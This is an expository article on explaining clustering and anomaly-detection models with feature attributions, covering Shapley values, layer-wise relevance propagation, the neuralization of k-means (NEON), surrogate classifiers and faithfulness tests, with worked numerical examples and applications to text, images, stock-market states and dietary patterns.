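# Explaining anomaly detectors and clustering with feature attributions

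## What anomaly detectors and clustering produce, and how features are credited for it

Clustering sorts data points into groups of similar points, and anomaly detection finds points that do not resemble the rest. Both are forms of unsupervised machine learning, which means the algorithm receives measurements without labels showing, for example, which group a customer belongs to or which card payment was fraudulent. The data may have dozens or thousands of features, which are measured quantities such as a temperature or an amount spent. The output is only a group number or a single score, and it does not show which features were responsible. Researchers first built methods for tracing outputs back to the features in classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, and later applied these methods to clustering and anomaly detection.

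### Groups and scores

K-means is among the best-known clustering algorithms. The user picks the number of clusters, and the algorithm finds that many centroids (centre points) so as to minimise the total squared distance between each data point and its nearest centroid. A point $x$ then goes to cluster $c$, with centroid $\mu_c$, if

$$\|x-\mu_c\|^2 < \|x-\mu_k\|^2 \quad \text{for every other cluster } k.$$

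Suppose there are two features and two centroids, at (0, 0) and (10, 10). The point (2, 1) has squared distances of 5 and 145 to them, so it belongs to the first cluster. With these centroids, a point belongs to the first cluster whenever its two features add up to less than 10.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, it lies where the probability density of normal data is at or below some threshold. That density is usually unknown, and examples of anomalies tend to be rare, varied and unlabelled, so the common approach is to fit a model to mostly normal data and measure how far a new point departs from it. This measure is called the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

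Some detectors score a point by its distance to its nearest neighbours or to the nearest cluster centre. Others estimate a density $p(x)$ and use $-\log p(x)$ as the score, so a tenfold drop in density raises the score by about 2.3. The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, which helps when some normal regions are sparser than others.

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder $f$, which compresses the input to a few numbers, and a decoder $g$, which rebuilds the input from them. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal points well and, ideally, unusual points badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, $\|x-g(f(x))\|^2$, which is a sum with one term per feature. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, warn against relying on these terms as an explanation, because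 a healthy feature can have a large error when a feature that normally moves with it has gone wrong.

The third kind of score comes from a learned boundary. A one-class support vector machine fits a surface around most of the normal data and scores each point by its position relative to that surface. *Hunting for "Oddballs" with Machine Learning* (2026) uses all three kinds to search for unusual exoplanets in the spectra of starlight that has passed through their atmospheres. It compares reconstruction error, a one-class boundary, a distance score and the local outlier factor. Each kind of score defines "unusual" differently, so two detectors can flag the same planet for different reasons.

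### Dividing an output among the features

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output of a model. In most methods, the numbers add up to the difference between that output and the output at some reference input. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods share this additive form, and that only one solution within it, the Shapley value, has three properties they considered desirable. One of these is consistency, which means that a feature's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the joint payoff of a game among its players.

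Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values and every other feature takes a reference value, a stand-in for the feature's absence. With $d$ features, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the change in output when it joins the features already in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the feature's average marginal contribution over all orderings.

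Take the model $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$ at the point (2, 3), with reference values of 0. The output is 2 + 6 = 8, and with both features absent it is 0. Two features can enter in two orders:

| Order of entry | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 2 | 6 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

The credits of 5 and 3 add up to the output, 8. The second feature contributes nothing on its own, because the first multiplies it by zero. The two features split the 6 that they produce together.

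The answer depends on the reference values. If the reference for $x_2$ is 3 instead of 0, then $x_2$ equals its reference, its credit drops to 0, and $x_1$ receives all 8. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the same point with different references. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same effect with a simple product of two features. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so a ranking of features means little unless the reference is stated.

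Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values for a model's output. KernelSHAP works with any model that can be queried. It evaluates the model on a sample of feature subsets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

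Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the internal computations of a neural network and does not need to simulate absent features. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP divides the network's output among the neurons of the layer below, typically in proportion to what each contributed to the output. Each neuron's share is then divided among its own inputs, and so on down to the features. The total stays the same at every layer, but different attributions can meet this requirement, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear model. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2. One admissible rule returns 3 and −1. Another divides the 2 in proportion to absolute size and returns 1.5 and 0.5, which also sum to 2 but no longer show that the second feature lowered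 the output. LRP attributions therefore depend on the propagation rule, much as SHAP attributions depend on the reference value.

### What is missing without labels

These methods divide up a number, but cluster numbers are only labels, so cluster 2 is not twice cluster 1. Membership can be coded as 1 and non-membership as 0, but this discards most of the information. In the earlier example, the point is (2, 1) and the centroids are (0, 0) and (10, 10). If both features have a reference value of 6, replacing the first gives (6, 1) and replacing the second gives (2, 6), both of which still belong to the first cluster. Replacing one feature at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although replacing both moves the point to the other cluster. Shapley values do better because they include the joint replacement, but they give each feature exactly one half.

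A graded score shows the difference. If the score is the squared distance to the rival centroid minus the squared distance to the point's own, it starts at 140 and falls by 80 when the first feature is removed and by 100 when the second is. *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* (2024) found that graded, or soft, scores helped in a related task, the search for small changes that would move a point to another cluster. In tests on five datasets and two clustering algorithms, they improved the search over an existing method built for classifiers. Anomaly detectors have less of a problem here because most already produce a graded score.

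Some clustering algorithms also lack a rule for assigning new points to clusters. Spectral clustering, for example, works on a graph of similarities among the points it is given and groups only those points. SHAP needs the model's output at altered points such as (6, 1), which these algorithms can't provide unless someone reruns the clustering or adds an assignment rule.

There is also no correct answer against which to check the explanation. This is true for classifiers too. Sarpong and Commey note that no ground-truth attribution exists, and they cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But users can at least check a classifier's outputs against held-out labels, which is usually not possible with clusters.

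### Rewriting the model or copying it

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes two ways around these obstacles. Neuralization rewrites an existing clustering or anomaly model, without retraining, as a neural network that gives the same decisions. It works for k-means and some density estimators, among other models. The network has the graded output that the bare assignment lacked, and LRP can then be applied to the network.

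The alternative is a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the outputs of the first. For clustering, the surrogate is a classifier trained with the cluster assignments as labels. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) trains a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to tell one cluster from all the others. A surrogate can be used with any algorithm, including those with no rule for assigning new points. The usual check is label fidelity, the share of data points on which the surrogate and the original agree.

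High label fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate's attributions are right for the original clustering. Suppose that in the two-cluster example the features always rise and fall together, so that every point with a first feature below 5 also has a second feature below 5. A decision tree that uses only the first feature can then match k-means on every data point. Its label fidelity is 100%, but SHAP applied to it gives the second feature no credit, although k-means weights the two equally. K-means assigns the point (6, 1) to the first cluster, while the tree assigns it to the second. Label fidelity misses this disagreement because no data point lies there, but SHAP evaluates the model at points like this one. In *GALACTIC*, Fragkathoulas, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate for time-series clusters, require near-perfect agreement on the data, and explicitly claim nothing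 beyond that agreement.

In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) warn that a generic surrogate may introduce a Clever Hans effect that the original model didn't have, or fail to reproduce one that it did. A model shows this effect when it reaches correct outputs through irrelevant features. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. For algorithms that are hard to rewrite exactly, Kauffmann and colleagues recommend a surrogate built like k-means, so that it has less room to deviate from the original.

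### Testing an attribution

An explanation of a model should be faithful, meaning that the attribution should predict how the model responds when the features it names are removed or restored. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two tests of faithfulness for image classifiers. The deletion test removes features from most to least important and plots the model's output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test adds features in the same order to an empty or blurred input, and a large area is good. Both tests deliberately avoid human judgement. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful explanation has to highlight the road, but comparing it with a box that a person drew around the car would count that as a mistake.

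Kauffmann and colleagues adapted the insertion test to clusters by recording, after each feature is added, whether the point is assigned to its original cluster. When a surrogate is used, the result of a test can depend on whether it is run on the surrogate or the original model. The tree in the example above passes a deletion test run on the tree itself, because replacing the first feature with 6 flips its output, but the same replacement doesn't change the cluster that k-means assigns.

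Both tests depend on the choice of reference value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. They proved that this happens even in a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, while adding noise to it changes the output by its weight times the noise, so the two replacements favour different attribution methods. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images that looked far from natural. This is a particular problem for anomaly detectors because they are designed to flag unnatural inputs, so a poor replacement for the feature that caused the anomaly can raise the anomaly score instead of lowering it.

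The other common test uses planted anomalies. The experimenter alters chosen features in normal data and checks whether the attribution ranks those features first. Takeishi and Kawahara tested their method partly in this way. Unlike with real data, the experimenter knows which features were altered, but other features may also contribute to the anomaly score. If altering one sensor's readings causes an autoencoder to reconstruct a second sensor's readings badly, an attribution that credits the second sensor may describe the score accurately and still fail the test.

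That case shows why it helps to separate three questions. Suppose a detector raises an alarm about a pump, and the alarm is attributed to vibration. The first question is why the model gave this output, which deletion and insertion tests can help answer within the limits just described. The second is whether the output is right and the pump really is in an unusual state. An attribution can give reason for doubt, for example if it credits the serial number, but even a perfectly faithful attribution can accompany a false alarm. In clustering, the corresponding question is whether the groups exist at all, since k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests. The third question is what physically caused the reading. A worn bearing and a loose sensor could produce the same numbers, and therefore the same score and attribution. Takeishi and Kawahara hold that rigorously localising a fault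 requires a physical or causal model of the system, which is often unavailable in practice, and they offer attribution of the score as a source of partial clues.

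## K-means rewritten as a neural network and explained with LRP

Kauffmann and colleagues developed neuralization for k-means and call their method NEON, after its two steps, neuralization and propagation with LRP. The centroids determine all the neural network's weights. The network matches k-means at every point, including altered points far from the data, where a surrogate can go wrong.

### From distances to a two-layer network

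Take a point $x$, the cluster $c$ to which it belongs and one rival cluster $k$. Let $h_k$ be the squared distance to the rival centroid minus the squared distance to the point's own centroid:

$$h_k=\|x-\mu_k\|^2-\|x-\mu_c\|^2.$$

A positive $h_k$ means that the point is closer to its own centroid. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$h_k=\big(\|x\|^2-2\mu_k^\top x+\|\mu_k\|^2\big)-\big(\|x\|^2-2\mu_c^\top x+\|\mu_c\|^2\big).$$

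The term $\|x\|^2$ appears in both brackets and cancels. Each squared distance is a curved function of $x$, but their difference is linear:

$$h_k=w_k^\top x+b_k,\qquad w_k=2(\mu_c-\mu_k),\qquad b_k=\|\mu_k\|^2-\|\mu_c\|^2.$$

This is the computation of a linear neuron, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The first layer of the network has one such neuron for each rival cluster. K-means assigns the point to $c$ only if every $h_k$ is positive, which is the same as requiring the smallest one to be positive. The second layer therefore takes the minimum:

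$$f_c=\min_{k\neq c} h_k.$$

The output $f_c$ is positive exactly when k-means assigns the point to cluster $c$, and its size is then the margin over the next-closest cluster. Each cluster has its own network.

Suppose the centroids are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6). The point (1, 1) has squared distances of 2, 10 and 26 to them, so it belongs to the first cluster. The comparison with the centroid at (4, 0) has weights (−8, 0) and constant 16, so $h$ = −8 + 16 = 8. The comparison with the centroid at (0, 6) has weights (0, −12) and constant 36, so $h$ = −12 + 36 = 24. These values match the differences in squared distance, 10 − 2 and 26 − 2. The network outputs the minimum, 8.

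### Passing the score back to the features

LRP now divides the 8 between the two features. It works backwards, first dividing the output among the rivals and then dividing each rival's share, called its relevance, between the features.

Giving everything to the nearest rival would be the obvious way to go back through a minimum. Kauffmann and colleagues use a softer version, the min-take-most rule, which resembles one from their earlier work on distance-based anomaly detectors:

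$$R_k=\frac{\exp(-\beta h_k)}{\sum_{l\neq c}\exp(-\beta h_l)}\,f_c.$$

The nearest rival, with the smallest $h_k$, receives the largest share. The stiffness $\beta$ controls how unequal the shares are. In the example, they come out as follows:

| Stiffness $\beta$ | Relevance of the rival at (4, 0) | Relevance of the rival at (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 7.05 | 0.95 |
| Very large | 8 | 0 |

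The soft version prevents sudden jumps in relevance. Suppose the point moves up from (1, 2.3) to (1, 2.4), so that its nearest rival changes from the one at (4, 0) to the one at (0, 6). With a very large $\beta$, all the relevance would switch from the first rival to the second. With $\beta$ = 1/8, the share of the rival at (4, 0) only falls from 51% to 48%.

Kauffmann and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 divided by the average of $f_c$ over the dataset, so $\beta$ is 1/8 if the average score is 8. This makes the shares independent of the units of measurement. For example, converting every feature from metres to centimetres multiplies the squared distances by 10,000 and divides $\beta$ by 10,000, so the shares don't change.

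The second step uses the midpoint between the two centroids, $m_k=(\mu_c+\mu_k)/2$, as the reference:

$$R_i=\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{(x_i-m_{ik})\,w_{ik}}{\sum_j (x_j-m_{jk})\,w_{jk}}\,R_k.$$

The midpoint lies on the boundary between the two clusters, where $h_k$ is zero, so the denominator equals $h_k$ and each fraction is the proportion of $h_k$ that comes from feature $i$. For the rival at (4, 0), the midpoint is (2, 0). The first feature contributes (1 − 2) × (−8) = 8 and the second contributes nothing, so the first feature receives all of the 7.05. For the rival at (0, 6), the midpoint is (0, 3), and the second feature receives all of the 0.95. The two attributions add up to the output of 8. This conservation property always holds for k-means, because the rivals' shares add up to $f_c$ and the fractions for each rival add up to 1.

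The midpoint rule has a simpler form, which Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, derive for a related model:

$$(x_i-m_{ik})\,w_{ik}=(x_i-\mu_{ik})^2-(x_i-\mu_{ic})^2.$$

A feature contributes positively against a rival cluster if the point's value is closer to the value at its own centroid than to the value at the rival's, and negatively if the reverse is true. For plain k-means, the procedure therefore amounts to subtracting squared distances one feature at a time and combining the results over the rivals. A feature recorded in smaller units has larger numerical values, so it tends to receive a larger attribution. This is faithful to the model, since k-means also gives such a feature more weight, but it means that a large attribution may reflect a choice of units.

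### When the result is a Shapley value

With two clusters, each cluster has only one rival, so $f_c$ is linear in $x$. In a linear model, a feature's marginal contribution is the same regardless of which features were added before it, so its Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its reference value. Kauffmann and colleagues prove that the LRP rules return exactly these Shapley values when the reference is the midpoint.

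The earlier two-cluster example had centroids at (0, 0) and (10, 10) and a score of 140 for the point (2, 1). With the midpoint (5, 5) as the reference, the attributions are 60 and 80, which add up to the score. The earlier reference, (6, 6), gave 80 and 100, which add up to 40 more than the score because the score at (6, 6) is −40 instead of zero. The calculation takes one step per feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values, by contrast, is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for arbitrary models is unlikely to exist.

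With more than two clusters, Kauffmann and colleagues prove a narrower result, for the minimum alone and for $\beta$ = 0. They treat the $h_k$ as the players and zero as the reference value. Since the $h_k$ are positive and players that haven't joined are set to zero, the minimum stays at zero until the last player joins, and that player gets all the credit. Each player comes last in the same fraction of orderings, so all receive equal credit, as they do under the min-take-most rule with $\beta$ = 0.

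Setting every $h_k$ to zero corresponds to a point equally far from all the centroids. Such a point does not always exist, but in the three-cluster example it is (2, 3). Replacing either feature of (1, 1) with its value at (2, 3) reduces the score to zero, so both features have a Shapley value of 4. LRP with its default setting returned 7.05 and 0.95.

The equal split treats both alternative clusters as equally relevant, while the LRP result mostly explains why the point is not in the cluster at (4, 0), the most likely alternative. The LRP result seems more useful to someone who wants to know why a borderline customer was placed in one group rather than a neighboring one, but it lacks the Shapley value's formal guarantees.

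### Curved clusters

K-means separates any two clusters with a flat boundary. Kernel k-means can draw curved ones. It compares points through a similarity such as $\exp(-\lambda\|x-u\|^2)$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between $x$ and $u$ grows. Kauffmann and colleagues represent each cluster by a set of points called support vectors and define the distance from $x$ to the cluster as a soft minimum of its squared distances to them:

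$$d_c(x)=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(\frac{1}{|C_c|}\sum_{i\in C_c}\exp(-\lambda\|x-u_i\|^2)\Big).$$

Here $C_c$ is the set of support vectors of cluster $c$. If a cluster has two support vectors, at squared distances of 1 and 9, the soft minimum is 1.69 for $\lambda$ = 1 and 1.07 for $\lambda$ = 10. The closest support vector has the most influence on the soft minimum, and its influence increases with $\lambda$.

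The network exactly reproduces assignments based on this soft minimum. Ordinary kernel k-means uses a slightly different distance, measured to a centroid in feature space. Both give the same assignments if all the centroids have the same norm in that space, which is roughly true when the clusters are equally spread out. The rewriting is therefore exact for every k-means model but may be only approximate for an existing kernel k-means model.

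The network has four layers. The first has a linear neuron for every pair of support vectors, one from the point's own cluster and one from a rival cluster. Each neuron computes how much closer the point is to the support vector from its own cluster. The second layer takes a soft maximum over the own cluster's support vectors, the third takes a soft minimum over each rival's support vectors, and the fourth takes the ordinary minimum over the rivals.

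Kauffmann and colleagues pair the support vectors to make the network's first layer linear, as they explain in the first version of the paper (June 2019). A network that computes each distance separately is much smaller, but its first layer is not linear, so its neurons no longer respond to particular directions among the input features. Pairing makes the number of neurons grow quadratically with the number of support vectors. With 10 support vectors per cluster and 20 clusters, the network for one cluster has 10 × 10 × 19 = 1,900 neurons in its first layer. With 1,000 support vectors per cluster, it would have 19 million. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend using about 10 per cluster, or else skipping the parts of the network that barely affect the output. In later work on classifiers, Bley and colleagues found that the sum over pairs splits into two separate sums, so the computation grows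 only linearly. The pair weights in kernel k-means have the same product form, so the same split should work there too.

The backward pass uses the same two rules with one change. When relevance reaches a pair neuron whose output is close to zero, there is no sensible basis for dividing that relevance among the features. Kauffmann and colleagues let part of it disappear, so the attributions no longer have to add up to the score. They also recommend this kernel model as the k-means-like surrogate for other algorithms.

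### Clusters inside a deep network

Deep clustering passes the input through a neural network and then groups the resulting activations, the outputs of the network's internal neurons. If the grouping uses k-means, the two layers derived above go on top of the network. LRP passes the score back through those two layers to the activations, and from there to the pixels using the rules for ordinary classifiers.

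Other deep clustering methods, such as SCAN, give each cluster a probability. The score is then the logarithm of the assigned cluster's probability divided by that of the most likely other cluster. This is again a minimum of linear functions of the activations. The logarithm helps because probabilities level off near 1, so a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks small even though the odds grow from 99:1 to 999:1.

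### How well the attributions predict the assignment

Kauffmann and colleagues tested NEON with their cluster version of the insertion test. They filled in the missing features with values from data points that resembled the point on the features already added, or with zeros for deep networks. The score is the area under the resulting curve, from 0 to 100. A score of 80 means the partly completed point was in the right cluster at about 80% of the steps.

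They compared NEON with several simpler methods. One ranks features by the effect of removing each on its own. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the slope of the model's output along a straight line from the origin to the point. A third ranks features by their squared values, without using the clustering model. The table shows 7 of the 16 models.

| Data and model | Clusters | Random order | Squared values | Removing one feature | Integrated gradients | NEON |
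|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, k-means | 6 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 77.0 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Census, k-means | 7 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Sales, kernel k-means | 6 | 82.3 | 87.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 87.2 |
| Newsgroups, kernel k-means | 20 | 40.1 | 42.8 | 51.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| STL-10 images, SCAN | 10 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 85.8 |
| STL-10 images, SCAN | 100 | 38.7 | 49.0 | 31.8 | 25.5 | 55.4 |
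| STL-10 images, SCAN | 1,000 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 23.4 |

NEON had the highest score on 14 of the 16 models. On most of the tabular datasets, ranking features by removing them one at a time did little better than ranking them randomly, as expected if several features have to change before a point switches clusters.

The squared values score within 0.1 points of NEON on the census data and slightly higher than NEON on the sales data, so a high score on these two datasets is weak evidence that an attribution reflects the model. Kauffmann and colleagues had standardised these datasets to an average of zero, which means a large squared value marks a measurement that is far from average. Adding these unusual measurements first is apparently enough to identify the cluster in many cases. The other results are more convincing, because NEON beats the squared values by 12 points on the newsgroup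 data and 17 points on the 10-cluster image data.

Another baseline subtracts squared distances feature by feature, using only the nearest rival. By the identity above, this is NEON with a very large $\beta$, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of spreading relevance over several rivals. That benefit was between 1.7 and 4.0 points on the five k-means datasets. With only two clusters the methods are identical, and Kauffmann and colleagues found equal scores in that case.

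NEON clearly fails on the SCAN model with 1,000 clusters, where it is barely better than a random order and 9 points behind the squared values. Kauffmann and colleagues trace the problem to the backward pass through the image network, which uses a rule called LRP-γ. Its parameter γ controls how strongly positive contributions outweigh negative ones. With a larger γ than their default of 0.1, NEON again became the best method. But they found this by looking at the test score, and the baselines had no comparable setting to adjust. Someone explaining a new deep clustering model would have to run the same test to find out whether the default works. The stiffness $\beta$ was less of a problem, since its default was close to the best value on most models and a poor choice usually made the results only slightly worse.

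The image tests also used a different kind of feature from the other tests. Their attributions went to 256 feature maps in the middle of the network rather than to pixels. Each map records where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Kauffmann and colleagues also replaced SCAN's usual image network with VGG-16, an older image classifier for which researchers had tested LRP rules extensively. The modified model grouped 72.6% of the images correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original SCAN.

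For k-means, NEON is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. For kernel k-means, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of support vectors. It then takes less computation than integrated gradients with 10 steps only if each cluster has fewer than 10 support vectors.

### Do sensible words vindicate a clustering?

The newsgroup data consist of messages posted to 20 public mailing lists around 1996. Kauffmann and colleagues removed headers, footers and quotations. They represented each word by a vector of 300 numbers, with similar vectors for words with related meanings, and averaged the word vectors in each message. They started kernel k-means with the messages grouped by their true mailing lists, which the algorithm then adjusted.

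The final clusters agreed poorly with the lists. The adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for identical groupings and around zero for chance agreement, was 32%. When Kauffmann and colleagues fixed the assignments to the true lists during training, the model reached only 45%. So part of the disagreement comes from the limits of the model and the word vectors, and part from the algorithm finding other groups.

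Readers could not interpret an attribution to the 300 numbers, so Kauffmann and colleagues attributed the result to individual words. They merged the averaging of the word vectors with the network's first layer, which is possible because both are linear. The merged layer receives each word separately, which let them give every word a single relevance score and highlight the important ones.

In the first of two example pairs, a message from a Windows list and a message from a for-sale list landed in the same cluster. The highlighted words included "version", "DOS", "windows" and "ghostscript", and both writers were discussing software versions. In the second pair, a message about Mercury's orbit from a space list was clustered with a message from an atheism list, which argued that people can observe atoms but not morals. The highlighted words included "Einstein", "atoms", "motion" and "smallest".

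Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these explanations support the clusters, although the low index would normally be a reason to reject them. The first pair partly supports this conclusion. A low index can mean that the clusters are meaningless, or that they are meaningful but cut across the mailing lists. A cluster about software versions would be the second kind.

Still, the evidence is thin, consisting of four messages that Kauffmann and colleagues selected. One would also expect sensible words from almost any clustering of these vectors. Related words have similar vectors, so two messages in the same region will tend to share related words, even if its boundaries are arbitrary. The study lacks a useful control, which would be to highlight words for arbitrary clusters too and ask readers to judge both sets without knowing which is which.

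The atheism message raises a different problem. Its writer mentions atoms to make a point about morality, and someone sorting messages by subject would not put it with astronomy. The highlighted words explain the assignment well, but they seem to reveal a mistake more than they justify it. Such explanations can apparently be stronger evidence against a clustering than for it. Highlighted greetings or remnants of signatures, for example, would have been a good reason to distrust the clusters.

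### Clusters of activations in VGG-16

Kauffmann and colleagues also used clustering to examine VGG-16, an image network with five blocks of layers. Each block produces a grid of activation vectors, one for each location in the image. They fed in a single image, grouped the vectors from one block into eight clusters with k-means, and traced each cluster's score back to the pixels. The resulting eight heatmaps summarise how that block represents the image.

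For an artificial image of a spiral, the clusters in block 3 corresponded to edges at particular angles and were most selective for horizontal and vertical edges. The clusters in block 4 responded to which way the line curved. For a painting of dogs playing poker, block 3 had one cluster for the green background and another for fur texture. Block 5 had clusters for the lamp, a picture on the wall and the dogs, and the dog cluster no longer depended on fur. Kauffmann and colleagues take this as showing how the network builds up from edges and textures to objects, though two images are too few to establish how general this progression is.

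They then ran a larger test on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. With four clusters per image, they matched the heatmaps to the outlines and measured the similarity. NEON did better than the alternatives at every block except the last, where a version of NetDissect, a method that learns from labelled examples of visual concepts, did better. The match was best in the early blocks, perhaps because colour and texture cover a whole object while later blocks respond only to its most distinctive parts. This test measures whether the clusters and heatmaps together pick out objects that people recognise. Like the test with boxes drawn around cars, it does not measure faithfulness.

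Each of these analyses covers one block at a time. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) measure the relevance that flows jointly through chosen groups of neurons in several layers (*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*). They scale the total relevance to 1 so that values from different layers are comparable. In VGG-16, they identified interacting groups of neurons that focus on characteristic features of an image's class. A single-layer analysis may overlook these groups.

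### Market states in the S&P 500

Wand, Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500*, used the method to find out which pairs of industrial sectors distinguish the recurring states of the American stock market. Earlier studies had found about eight such states, which differ in how strongly the sectors move together. Wand and colleagues took the daily prices of 249 companies from 1992 to 2012, combined them into 10 sectors and calculated the 45 correlations between sectors over a moving window of 40 trading days. They grouped the days into eight clusters with k-means.

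Wand and colleagues had to condense the 45 LRP attributions for each day into a ranking for each cluster. A few days had extreme values that made averages unreliable, so the team preferred to count how often each correlation was the most important one of the day. In most clusters, a few correlations led this count by a wide margin. LRP gives importance to features that distinguish a cluster from its competitors, so these correlations were not always unusually high or low.

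To check the ranking, they took the top correlation from each cluster, eight in total, and trained neural networks to predict the cluster from these alone. The networks were right on 89.5% of days on average. Networks trained on eight correlations chosen randomly from the rest did noticeably worse.

This shows that the selected correlations carry most of the information about the clusters, which is useful for tracking the market with less data. It is weaker evidence about how k-means uses them, because the retrained networks could rely on links between the eight correlations and the other 37. Random selection is also an easy baseline to beat. Picking the eight correlations on which the centroids differ most would be a harder one, and it requires no attribution method. Consecutive days share 39 of their 40 days of data, so if the days were split randomly into training and test sets, the 89.5%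 is probably too optimistic. That would affect all the networks, so it should not change their ranking.

Wand and colleagues argue that LRP suits this problem because the correlations depend on one another and LRP considers them all at once. The k-means formula only partly supports this. When a cluster is compared with a competing one, a feature's relevance depends on its value at the data point and at the two centroids, and other features affect it only through the weight given to the competing cluster. If two correlations always moved together, both would receive full relevance. This matches k-means, which counts both, but it doesn't reveal that they are redundant.

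Energy and information technology each appeared in three of the eight selected correlations. Wand and colleagues suggest that the energy sector strongly influences whether the economy is in crisis or growing, since all other activity needs energy. The attributions can't establish that, because they only explain how an algorithm sorted days. Wand and colleagues are more careful about information technology, linking its role to the dot-com bubble during the period. They also note that they excluded companies that went bankrupt or merged, that the official sector definitions changed over the 20 years, and that their correlations capture only linear relationships.

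### The same idea for classifiers

Bley and colleagues extended neuralization to k-nearest neighbours and the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, two widely used classifiers that, like k-means, decide by comparing distances. With five neighbours, k-nearest neighbours gives a point the majority label among its five closest training points. Equivalently, one can find the third-closest training point of each class and choose the class whose point is nearer. This again compares two squared distances, so the difference is linear in the input. For the support vector machine, taking logarithms turns the class comparison into one between soft minimum distances. Both networks reproduce the original decisions exactly.

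These models use labelled data, so Bley and colleagues could compare their method with standard ones on ordinary classification tasks. They used a deletion test that records whether the classification changes, scored from −1 to 1, where lower is better. For k-nearest neighbours, their method beat both SHAP and removing single features on 9 of 11 datasets. For support vector machines, it ranked first or second on 8 of 11.

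The largest gains were on images. On chest X-rays classified with k-nearest neighbours, the new method scored 0.19 and SHAP scored 0.85. But the SHAP estimates used only 10 random feature orderings, very few for images with 784 pixels. On tables with six to eight features, the two methods were mostly close, and SHAP was ahead on some. The results therefore show that neuralization is much more accurate for the same or less computation, but not that it would beat well-estimated Shapley values.

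Bley and colleagues also separated the effect of the rewriting from that of LRP, which the tests on clustering had not done. They applied a simple gradient-based attribution first to the original support vector machine and then to its neuralized form. The rewriting alone improved the score on every dataset, and replacing the gradient method with LRP improved it further. The rewriting helps because the original function has peaks and dips around the training points, so its slope often doesn't point towards the decision boundary. The rewritten function has the same boundary without them.

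Their experiments also tested the choice of reference, varying it between the origin, which is the average point in standardised data, and the midpoint between support vectors of opposite classes. The origin worked best for nearly linear support vector machines, and a reference near the midpoint worked best for strongly curved ones. For k-nearest neighbours they settled on a point 80% of the way from the origin to the midpoint. Using the midpoint makes the attributions for two-cluster k-means Shapley values, but for these classifiers it is often not the reference whose attributions best predict how the model responds.

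## A classifier trained on cluster labels and explained with SHAP

Neuralization needs a formula for the cluster boundaries. A common alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on the cluster labels and apply SHAP to it. This requires only the data and the labels, and standard software handles every step. Yu and Chiu (2026) used this method in *An Explainable Unsupervised-to-Supervised Machine Learning Framework for Dietary Pattern Discovery* to describe how adults in the UK eat.

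### Four dietary patterns in a UK survey

The data came from the National Diet and Nutrition Survey, whose participants reported what they ate on up to four days. Yu and Chiu described each of the 2,146 adults surveyed between 2019 and 2023 by 25 features, such as fibre, sodium and meat per 1,000 kilocalories. Dividing by energy intake keeps the clustering from simply grouping people by how much they eat. They also capped extreme values and rescaled every feature to the same mean and spread.

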